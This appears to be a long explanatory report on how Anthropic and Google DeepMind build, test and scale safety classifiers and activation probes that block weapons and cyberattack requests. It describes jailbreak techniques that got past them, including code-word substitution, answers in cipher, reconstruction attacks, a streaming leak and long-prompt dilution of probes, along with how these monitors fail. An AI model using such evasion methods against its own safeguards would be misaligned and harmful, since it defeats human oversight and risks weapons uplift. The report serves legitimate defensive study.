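For two months, Anthropic paid people to look for ways past its first Constitutional Classifiers, so the attackers could learn from what the system blocked. Sharma and colleagues, who built the classifiers, varied model size, the amount of training data and its variety in separate experiments, which few developers of safety classifiers have published. The team did not train on conversations from Claude's users, so their results can't show what data resembling real use would have added.

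### Turning a list of rules into a training set

The "constitution" is a list of topics the classifier should block or allow. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, making or dispersing the most dangerous chemicals, and permits school chemistry, common medicines and cooking. It also permits harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as how to make a fake ID, because the team wanted these classifiers to catch only one kind of harm.

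Sharma and colleagues went from this list to a working classifier in five steps:

1. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful, and not to refuse, wrote requests on each topic, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
2. The team applied "transformations" to these texts. They translated or paraphrased them, changed the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, or combined several of these changes.
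3. For some versions, they added attacks from automated red teaming. A model outlined a long conversation meant to trick the target, then filled in each part.
4. They added a pool of ordinary harmless prompts and answers.
5. They fine-tuned one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

Attacks generated by automated red teaming, together with a similar number of harmless questions about the same topics, generally made up under 2% of the training examples. Many attacks got the target model to say something harmful that did not answer the original question, and training on these made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answers. This data helped the prototype, but the team left it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the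 forbidden topics.

Training the output classifier posed a further problem. Each label applies to a complete answer, but the classifier has to judge the answer while Claude is still writing it. Once the system has stopped an answer it can't take that back, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. But a classifier trained only on its highest score learns from one token at a time, which made training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended two scores. With s for the score at the current token and m for the highest score so far, they trained on:

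p = (1 − ω) · s + ω · m

The weight ω starts at 0, so at first every token provides a learning signal. It rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, when training matches how the classifier works in use. In a test on 10,000 attacks, the resulting system stopped the answer only after too much harmful text had appeared in 117 cases.

Two smaller experiments changed the design and kept the data the same. In the first, the classifiers did better when they classified text by predicting the next word, as language models normally do, than when they used a separate scoring layer, and the difference was larger for the input classifier. Sharma and colleagues still used a scoring layer for outputs, because it made it simpler to check an answer as it streams to the user. In the second, classifiers built from the raw pretrained model did better than those built from a version already trained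 as a chatbot. Chatbot training had probably taught the model a standard of harm that differed from the constitution's. For example, the model might treat any talk of explosives as harmful, when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

### What size, quantity and variety each added

The main experiments measured the detection rate under fixed limits on false positives. The table shows what varied in each.

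| What varied | Range | What stayed the same | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Five sizes, from the Claude 3 Sonnet series | Amount of data and training settings | Rose consistently |
| Data quantity | From 1/64 of the training set to all of it | Model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Rose substantially |
| Number of transformations | 1 to 66 for inputs, 0 to 11 for outputs | Amount of data, at a quarter of the full set | Generally rose |

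All three changes helped, but the results do not show which helped most. Sharma and colleagues plotted the detection rates without giving the underlying numbers, and they labeled the five models only from XS to XL. The amount of data doubled six times across the data experiment, and the increase from 1 to 66 transformations is also about six doublings. Without the model sizes, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the gain from doubling model size.

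Comparing slopes would be awkward even with exact figures, because a classifier that already catches most attacks has little room to improve. Going from 50% detection to 60% removes a fifth of the missed attacks, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The slope therefore depends on where each curve starts, and the experiments started from different models and different amounts of data. The doublings aren't equivalent either, because only a larger model increases the compute needed for every later check.

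Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on held-out attacks, which agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models generalised better from the attacks they trained on.

The output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the full set. The team had kept certain ways of disguising prompts out of the training data, but the answers to those prompts could still look much like the answers in training. Some of the disguises also made Claude write worse answers, which the classifier may have been more likely to flag. Therefore, only the input classifier's held-out results are a real test against unfamiliar attacks.

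The experiment on transformations is the cleanest test of variety, because the amount of data stayed the same. With 66 transformations, the classifier saw fewer examples of each one and still tended to do better. Peng and colleagues had likewise found that generated variants of a jailbreak helped more than repeated copies of it. But the experiment did not test realism, because the team chose transformations to cover many possible disguises, whether or not attackers often use them.

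To measure realism, a developer could replace part of the synthetic data with an equal number of real conversations, train the same model on each version of the data and test both resulting classifiers on later traffic. Sharma and colleagues did not run this experiment. Markov and colleagues had compared live and synthetic examples at OpenAI and found the live ones far more useful. Anthropic's rising curves are not evidence against that result, since they show only that more synthetic data is better than less.

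### Harmless examples and expert questions

The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without synthetic examples based on the permitted topics, using the same pool of ordinary harmless text for both. Adding the examples improved detection by over 40%. The examples contain no attacks, but they let the team lower the threshold for flagging text without exceeding the limits on false positives.

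The team also removed one group of permitted topics at a time: harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. To learn how narrow their task was, the classifiers therefore needed examples from well outside chemistry as well as harmless chemistry questions that resemble forbidden ones.

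Preliminary experiments suggested that a developer can keep improving the list of permitted topics by finding topics on which the current classifier refuses too much, adding them and retraining. This brings some information from use into the training data, even if a model writes all the examples. Banks and email providers do something similar when they retrain on false alarms, but their examples are real.

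Larger classifiers may wrongly flag fewer harmless questions that require expert knowledge. The chemical-weapons classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer questions from both at the same detection rate. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these errors come mainly from limited capability and should become less common as models improve. But they held the detection rate at 20% for this comparison, far below what a working safeguard needs, so larger models might help less at a realistic threshold.

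Ordinary users who ask about chemistry also get more refusals than other users. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, which is about nine times the increase they caused on general Claude.ai traffic.

### A small trained model against a larger prompted one

Sharma and colleagues also compared their Haiku classifiers with prompted classifiers built on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried Sonnet with instructions alone, with instructions to reason in writing before deciding, and with 32 examples from the training data. All the systems guarded the same model against the same held-out attacks.

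The fine-tuned Haiku classifiers blocked the most attacks. They cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement. They also caused the smallest increase in refusals on Claude.ai, so a stricter threshold can't explain why they blocked more attacks. In this test, training on data made for the task helped more than using a larger model.

The Haiku classifiers were also the cheapest to run. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Checking it with the Haiku classifiers would add 23.7% to the cost of answering. Output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost five times as much as input tokens, which implies that the prompted Sonnet classifiers would have added about 89% without written reasoning and about 100% with it.

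The prompted classifiers were at a disadvantage not only because they were untrained, but also because their instructions described chemical weapons in general terms and left out the constitution's lists of forbidden and permitted topics. The Haiku classifiers had learned those boundaries from examples. A more detailed prompt might have narrowed the gap. In a separate test, it helped to increase the number of examples in the prompt from 2 to 32, using ones that Sonnet had previously got wrong. Each example makes the prompt longer, so the team could not keep adding them indefinitely.

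The comparison shows that a developer with good synthetic data could get better protection from a smaller model, at about a quarter of the added cost. But these were models from 2024, and a small trained classifier won't necessarily beat every larger prompted one, since a stronger general model may understand the rules well enough from instructions alone.

### How refusals fell from 44%

The red-teamed prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, while the later chemical-weapons version added 0.38 percentage points to Claude's existing refusals. Because the two systems covered different subjects, the more than hundredfold gap between these figures is not a like-for-like measure of improvement.

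| System | Classifiers built on | Subject | Refusals on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamed prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% |
| Improved version | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The same | About 1.74% |
| Improved version | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |

The fairer comparison is between the first two rows, where refusals fell about 25-fold. The 0.38-point increase is also uncertain. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant.

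A larger model can't explain the improvement, because Haiku is smaller than Sonnet. But Haiku was also a newer model, and at the same time the team expanded the list of permitted topics, generated more training data, used more transformations, improved the training settings and reset the thresholds. The prototype's thresholds were very strict, so resetting them may account for a large part of the improvement.

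But if the thresholds alone had changed, more attacks should have got through. Sharma and colleagues tested both systems on a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts, and fewer attacks succeeded against the improved version. This suggests that it was better at telling harmful from harmless. The test was somewhat unfair to the prototype, because the red-teamers had written their prompts to get past it and had never tried to beat the improved version.

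Some of the gain very probably came from the data. The experiment with the permitted topics showed a large benefit from harmless examples at fixed limits on false positives, and the experiments on quantity and variety also suggest that better data helped. But nobody has published results for the prototype with the new data and everything else unchanged, so the data's share of the 25-fold fall is unknown. Any gain from the data came from synthetic examples and a better list of topics, because Anthropic used real traffic only to measure refusals.

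Anthropic reported a similar pattern in May 2025, when it tested classifiers intended for release. It replayed attacks from the earlier red-teaming, using only those that had drawn out answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The prototype blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the new classifiers blocked 98.3%, so the new classifiers missed about a quarter as many. Anthropic says its production classifiers are smaller than the ones that red-teamers attacked. As before, the attacks had targeted the old system, and the figures do not separate the effect of new data from the effects of other changes.

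### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They had to get answers to ten dangerous questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from an unguarded model.

No participant found a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of them at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five, and the best participant got answers to six across all their reports. The hardest question was answered in 4 reports and the easiest in over 30, so a developer could badly underestimate a classifier by testing it with easy questions or overestimate it by testing with hard ones.

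The most successful participants mostly exploited the scoring. They replaced dangerous terms with vague or innocent ones, or asked for very long answers that were likely to mention many of the expected details by chance. The team read some of these answers and judged them less useful to an attacker than their scores indicated. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models.

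One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. It turned out that the system had sometimes kept showing text for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged it. The classifier had worked correctly, so better data, a larger model or a new architecture would not have fixed this flaw. Anthropic found it only because people attacked the complete system, since tests that score a classifier on stored examples would have missed it.

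In the replay of the red-teamers' prompts, about 14% of the sampled prompts succeeded against Claude with its usual safety training and no classifiers. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The second, fourfold reduction came from combining two classifiers, so it is a gain from architecture. The output classifier might have looked more effective if the team had added it first, because the input classifier had already blocked the easier attacks.

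Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate what partial protection is worth when a project has many steps. They assumed that an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, like their best red-teamer, and a partial one the other 40%. A step then succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Each step would succeed 95% of the time without classifiers and 77% of the time with them. Over 50 steps, classifiers would reduce the attacker's chance of success by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)^50, or about 36,000. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from mistakes, so the real reduction is probably much smaller.

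In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a system guarded by chemical-weapons classifiers to answer eight questions. The system held for five days. Then four of the 339 participants got it to answer all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. For seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers were less detailed on average than answers given without the classifiers, though participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

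The public attackers had some advantages over real ones. They could learn from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a would-be weapon maker could learn this only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the attackers could keep working on the same weaknesses. But a real attacker might have more time and a stronger motive than the prizes provided.

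Several of the successful methods relied on the output classifier not seeing the prompt. Participants had Claude answer in code, or replaced the name of a nerve agent with an innocent word such as "water". More training examples might help with common codes, but an attacker can invent a new one in every conversation. The later classifier by Cunningham and colleagues addresses this weakness through its design, since it also reads the prompt.

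## Anthropic's second classifiers: reading the whole exchange and adding probes

Cunningham and colleagues redesigned Anthropic's classifiers to stop attackers from hiding harmful answers in code, then changed the design twice more to reduce the compute the system needed. They trained every version on the kind of synthetic data that Sharma and colleagues had used. Their work, published in January 2026, is therefore the clearest example among today's AI safeguards of gains from better architecture, although the evidence is much stronger for the reduction in compute than for the gain in robustness.

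### What two separate classifiers missed

Further attacks on the first design exposed two weaknesses. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, such as a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble it. No single piece looks harmful to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model answer in riddles or in code words that the prompt defines, as some participants in the public test had done. An attacker who combined the two could get past both classifiers, even if the conversation was clearly harmful when read as a whole.

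These disguises also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but got 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the second attack left an attacker with little useful help. The first left much more, and the researchers worry that attackers will find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy even less.

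Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks each new batch of tokens the model writes along with everything before it. It stores its calculations for the earlier text so it doesn't repeat them for every batch. Reconstruction attacks often become detectable once the answer begins, because the model reassembles the pieces in ways that resemble the ciphers in the classifier's training data. Code words are also less effective as a disguise when the classifier has read their definitions.

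The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing input classifier, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, on answers as well as prompts, so its training data and base model stayed the same. Some of any gain could still come from scale as well as design, because the old output classifier had used a smaller model than Haiku. The new system checked answers with a larger model, and total compute rose by 50%. The researchers could have separated the two effects by testing the old design with a Haiku-sized output classifier.

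### Testing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red-teamers to attack four systems in turn. The third is a cascade of two exchange classifiers, and the fourth uses an activation probe as its first stage. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

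| System | Relative compute | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

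The vulnerability rate fell by more than half between the first two rows, but it rests on only 15 finds. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to beat. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 attempts, so each find had about a 24.5% chance of being against it. The probability that two or fewer of the 15 would fall there is:

0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.25

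Chance alone would produce a result this favourable about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's vulnerability rate runs from about one twentieth to about twice the old system's rate. Even these figures are too generous, because they assume that every attempt is independent. One person may send thousands of prompts while refining a single idea, and skilled red-teamers may each find several vulnerabilities.

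Attacks that worked on all eight questions give even less support. Red-teamers found four against the old system and one against the exchange classifier, or 0.0058 and 0.0044 per thousand attempts. The four took an average of 27 hours each, by the red-teamers' own estimates. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, which is encouraging but is only a single case.

The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because Sharma and colleagues had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. But the difference could have made attacks either harder or easier. Opus 4 may have refused more by itself, or it may have given better answers in disguised form, which would have helped attacks reach the required level of detail.

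Pooling the three systems that read the whole exchange makes the case somewhat stronger. They had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about one time in 22. However, the two later systems also had newer base models, and the rules for red-teamers had changed. Anthropic raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrow ones, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, which would make the later systems look weaker than they were.

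Anthropic also stopped deducting credits for each attempt, which probably had the opposite effect. When attempts don't use up credits, people make more of them for each serious idea, so the number of finds per thousand attempts falls even if the classifier is no better. In the test of the last system, red-teamers made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. Many of these must have come from scripts, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of human effort.

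The exchange classifier refused about half as much live traffic as the old system, so its lower vulnerability rate did not come from flagging more readily. Part of the drop in refusals could reflect different users and questions, because the two systems guarded different models in live use.

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38-point increase reported by Sharma and colleagues as the baseline. The drop is about 32% when measured against the old design in the table. Refusals rose by more than a third from the cascade that came just before the final system, so the last design step greatly reduced compute but did not reduce false alarms.

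### What a cascade saves

To offset the exchange classifier's extra cost, the researchers arranged a small and a large exchange classifier in a cascade. In an earlier study of cheap classifiers, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gave the formula for its cost:

cost = first stage + share escalated × second stage

The share escalated is in practice the share of harmless traffic that the first stage flags, since harmful conversations are too rare to affect the bill. In the cascade of 2026, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the second stage's cost as 1:

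1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore uses a little under half the compute of running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so escalating less would save little. Even with nothing escalated, the cascade would still use at least a third of the larger classifier's compute.

Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. Most of it came from switching to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and making their software more efficient, which together cut the cost by a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures above imply. A developer who copied only the two-stage design should therefore expect to roughly halve the cost.

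A cascade can also miss attacks because the larger classifier only checks what the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 98% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data. Attackers were about as successful against the cascade as against the single exchange classifier, but a better base model may have offset some loss from the cascade.

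### How the probe works

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first-stage classifier with a linear probe to further reduce the computation it required. As Claude processes a token, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

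As with Sharma and colleagues' output classifier, the labels describe whole exchanges but the probe must score every token. If two exchanges opened with the same harmless paragraph and one later turned harmful, ordinary training would label every token of that paragraph harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. This would push the probe towards a score of 50% for harmless text.

The researchers made two changes. The first was to smooth the scores. With z_t for the raw score at token t, the probe trains on the average of the last 16:

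z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Averaging scores across tokens keeps one odd token from causing a whole answer to be flagged. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The second change was to weight the penalties for wrong predictions. With y for the exchange's label and ℓ for the usual penalty (cross-entropy, which grows as the probe becomes more confident in a wrong answer), the probe minimises:

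loss = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

The weights add up to 1, and the highest scores get nearly all of the weight. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. For example, an exchange might have smoothed scores of −4, −4 and +3 at three points, where positive means harmful. The weights are then about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted penalty is about 0.06, because nearly all the weight is on the score that correctly indicates harm. A plain average would be 2.7, because it would also penalize the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted penalty is 3.0, while a plain average would be 1.0. The larger penalty suits this classifier because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of an answer.

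Ablations tested these details on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, with every version set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The full probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting roughly tripled that rate, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of safety research. The weighted loss also did better than the blended score of Sharma and colleagues. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than using much shorter or longer windows, and reading every layer worked better than reading only some. Because these tests changed one part of the design at a time, they are better evidence that architecture matters than the counts from the bounty programme.

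The probe did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built on Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. WildChat contains little advanced science, so matching the classifiers on it probably made the probe look slightly better than it is.

### A small classifier on a large model

The probe still relies on a large model. It reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, which is much larger than most safety classifiers, and its score depends on what Sonnet 4 has already computed. Anthropic's earlier study helps to show how much the large model contributes. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes and full classifiers on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them about biological weapons, and tested them on unfamiliar ways of disguising prompts and on red-teamers' attacks. They used the same Claude 3 model family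 as Sharma and colleagues, and this time gave approximate running costs for the four smaller sizes, which were 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the largest model's.

A probe with a running average did about as well as the 2% classifier while adding almost no compute. A probe that averaged the whole prompt did worse than even the 0.6% classifier, because a few dangerous sentences barely change the average of a long text. The two probes learned the same weights from the same data and differed only in how they combined scores.

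Retraining just the last layer of the largest model worked better still, matching the 25% classifier with a compute overhead of about 4% (an illustrative figure, as Anthropic keeps the exact one confidential). Classifiers made this way fitted their training data much worse than fully trained ones with similar test results. The researchers think that starting from the largest model helped these classifiers generalise. If so, this design works by letting a classifier that adds little compute benefit from the scale of a model the developer has already trained. Zhang and colleagues extended the idea with self-assessment, which reuses the stored computation of the whole conversation.

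The comparison may be unfair to the smaller models, which had trained on less text. Training them for longer could narrow the gap. The red-teamers had attacked other classifiers, and nobody had yet tried to beat these probes directly.

### Why the probe and a classifier work well together

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

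final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

On the red-team exchanges, this pair let through fewer attacks than either part alone. It also beat a pair of two external classifiers, although the probe takes far less compute to run than the second of those. This is probably because the probe's mistakes overlap less with the classifier's. When Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by score, the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other.

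Some arithmetic shows why that helps. If two classifiers have errors of equal variance v and correlation r, the average of their scores has an error variance of:

v × (1 + r) / 2

Averaging two scores removes only 5% of the variance when their correlation is 0.9, and 25% when it is 0.5. Two language models trained on the same examples for the same job are likely to misjudge the same attacks, so adding a second one helps little. The probe was trained on the same kind of data, but it uses the guarded model's activations and not only the text.

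The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, which slightly inflates every pair's results. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the effect on that pair's result is probably small.

The savings follow from the cost formula. The probe costs almost nothing, and it escalated about 5.5% of live traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

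0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of the 0.43 for the earlier cascade, which matches the fall from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table. The 43-fold reduction from the single exchange classifier therefore breaks down into factors of about 3 from newer models and software, 1.8 from the first cascade and 8 from the probe. Anthropic estimates the added cost at roughly 1% of serving Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers.

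Because the first stage uses so little compute, the total depends almost entirely on the share of traffic escalated to the classifier. On the stored test data, the probe and classifier together beat the classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute, which corresponds to escalating about 1% of traffic. Escalating 5.5%, as in live use, reduces compute about eighteenfold. A service for chemists or biologists would probably escalate more, and at 20% it would need nearly four times as much compute as Anthropic's trial for the same traffic.

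### Stronger attackers than the bounty programme

The final system had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, with only one vulnerability found. If it and the original design were equally robust, a difference this large in its favor would occur by chance about one time in seven. Cunningham and colleagues also note that this vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest find against any other system. But the original design had 13 finds, and the fastest of 13 would tend to be quicker than a single find even if the two systems were equally robust.

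No red-teamer in the programme found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in even half detail. The earlier cascade had also looked strong in the programme, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Automated attacks have since become much stronger. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed safety targets, describes an automated red-teaming system that the company tested on three later generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. On eight questions for each generation, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes had run for weeks or months. The rate at which human testers find vulnerabilities, even if low, is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would withstand an attacker with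 similar tools.

No classifier design helps when the classifier isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap when this happened.

### Whether more data would have helped

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges because adding more did not improve it. The probe also did about equally well when they replaced the original harmful-or-harmless labels with better ones, which were graded scores from a classifier built on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

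Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a full classifier kept improving as they added data, up to their full training set. A linear probe can learn only one weight per activation, so it probably stops improving sooner. Stripe's engineers had similarly found that extra transactions helped their neural network more than the older system. The gain from more data therefore depends partly on the classifier's design.

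The extra examples were more of the same synthetic kind, so the plateau is little evidence about the value of realistic data. A probe that has stopped improving with synthetic conversations might still improve with real ones, especially on the harmless scientific questions that it flags too often. Cunningham and colleagues list training data "more representative of production traffic" among the possible sources of further gains, alongside automated red teaming and synthetic examples aimed at the boundary between allowed and forbidden topics. They measured refusals on live traffic but did not report training on it.

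## Google's probes for Gemini: when design can stand in for realistic data

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their early probes failed on very long prompts. They measured the effect of training on such prompts and the effect of redesigning the probe instead. Few studies of safety classifiers compare data and design this directly.

### Requests that attackers and defenders share

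The probes check prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because people who defend computer systems ask for many of the same things as attackers. Programming questions, which are even more common, can also look similar. One harmless prompt in the study is a question about how attackers exploited a flaw in web software to breach the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.

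Sometimes a legitimate request differs from a harmful one only in who sends it. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google first offered a later model without the usual guardrails to trusted security professionals. A classifier that reads only the prompt can't tell these professionals from criminals who type the same words.

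### Training on short prompts and testing on long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. The attacks came from security experts, and much of the harmless text was real Google traffic with personal information removed. The training data also included multi-turn conversations, but the user gradually built up to an attack in only 41 of them.

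Several kinds of prompt appeared only in the tests:

- Long attacks, in which the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or inside a large amount of public computer code.
- Long harmless prompts, built in a similar way from ordinary coding requests and averaging more than 900,000 tokens.
- Existing jailbreaks, applied to short attacks.
- Automated red teaming, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story.

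The researchers discarded 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because the requests they contained also appeared in the training data. They set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. This procedure doesn't hold the false-positive rate at a set value.

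### Why averaging hides a short attack

The simplest probe scores each token as Anthropic's linear probe does, then averages the scores over the whole prompt. With x_j for the activations of a middle layer at token j, w for the learned weights and n for the number of tokens:

score = (1/n) · Σ_j w · x_j

Suppose a probe flags a prompt when its average token score is above 0. Each token in a ten-token harmful passage scores +6, and every other token scores −1. If the prompt is 20 tokens long, the average is +2.5 and the probe flags it. If the prompt is 1,000 tokens long, the average falls to −0.93 and the probe misses the attack.

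An attention probe, the best of the earlier designs, learns which tokens deserve more weight. A small neural network first turns each token's activations into a shorter list, y_j. The probe then uses two learned lists, q for the weights and v for the scores:

score = Σ_j e^(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j e^(q·y_j)

This works until the prompt gets too long. If each harmful token had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the ten-token passage would dominate 1,000 ordinary tokens, and the score would be about +5.4. Among 900,000 ordinary tokens, the passage would have only about 1% of the weight, and the score would fall to −0.9.

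The design that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token instead:

score = max_j (v · y_j)

Harmless text elsewhere can no longer dilute the passage, but a single odd token can trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

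The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It calculates an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. With α_j for the attention weight e^(q·y_j) and v_j for the token's score v·y_j:

score = max_t ( Σ_{j=t−9}^{t} α_j v_j / Σ_{j=t−9}^{t} α_j )

The table applies the designs to the imaginary prompts, with equal attention weights.

| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest ten-token average |
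|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, ten of them harmful | +2.5 | +6 | +6 |
| 1,000 tokens, ten of them harmful | −0.93 | +6 | +6 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one scoring +6 | −0.99 | +6 | −0.3 |

Only the last column gives the right answer in all three rows. The real probes repeat these calculations with several sets of learned lists, called heads, and add up the results. McKenzie and co-authors had introduced windows with plain averages in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes learned from synthetic data and still worked well on varied real-world text, so a probe doesn't always need realistic training examples.

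### Error rates on each kind of prompt

The table compares three probes trained without long prompts, an attention probe trained with them, and three prompted Gemini 2.5 models. Flash Lite is the lightest of these models and Pro is the most capable. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe | Attention probe, long training | Flash Lite | Flash | Pro |
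|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Short, about security | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 25.5 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| Several turns, about security | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 14.8 | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| Long, ordinary | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
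| Several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 27.4 | 13.5 | 20.9 |
| Long | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 55.4 | 6.1 | 13.4 |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
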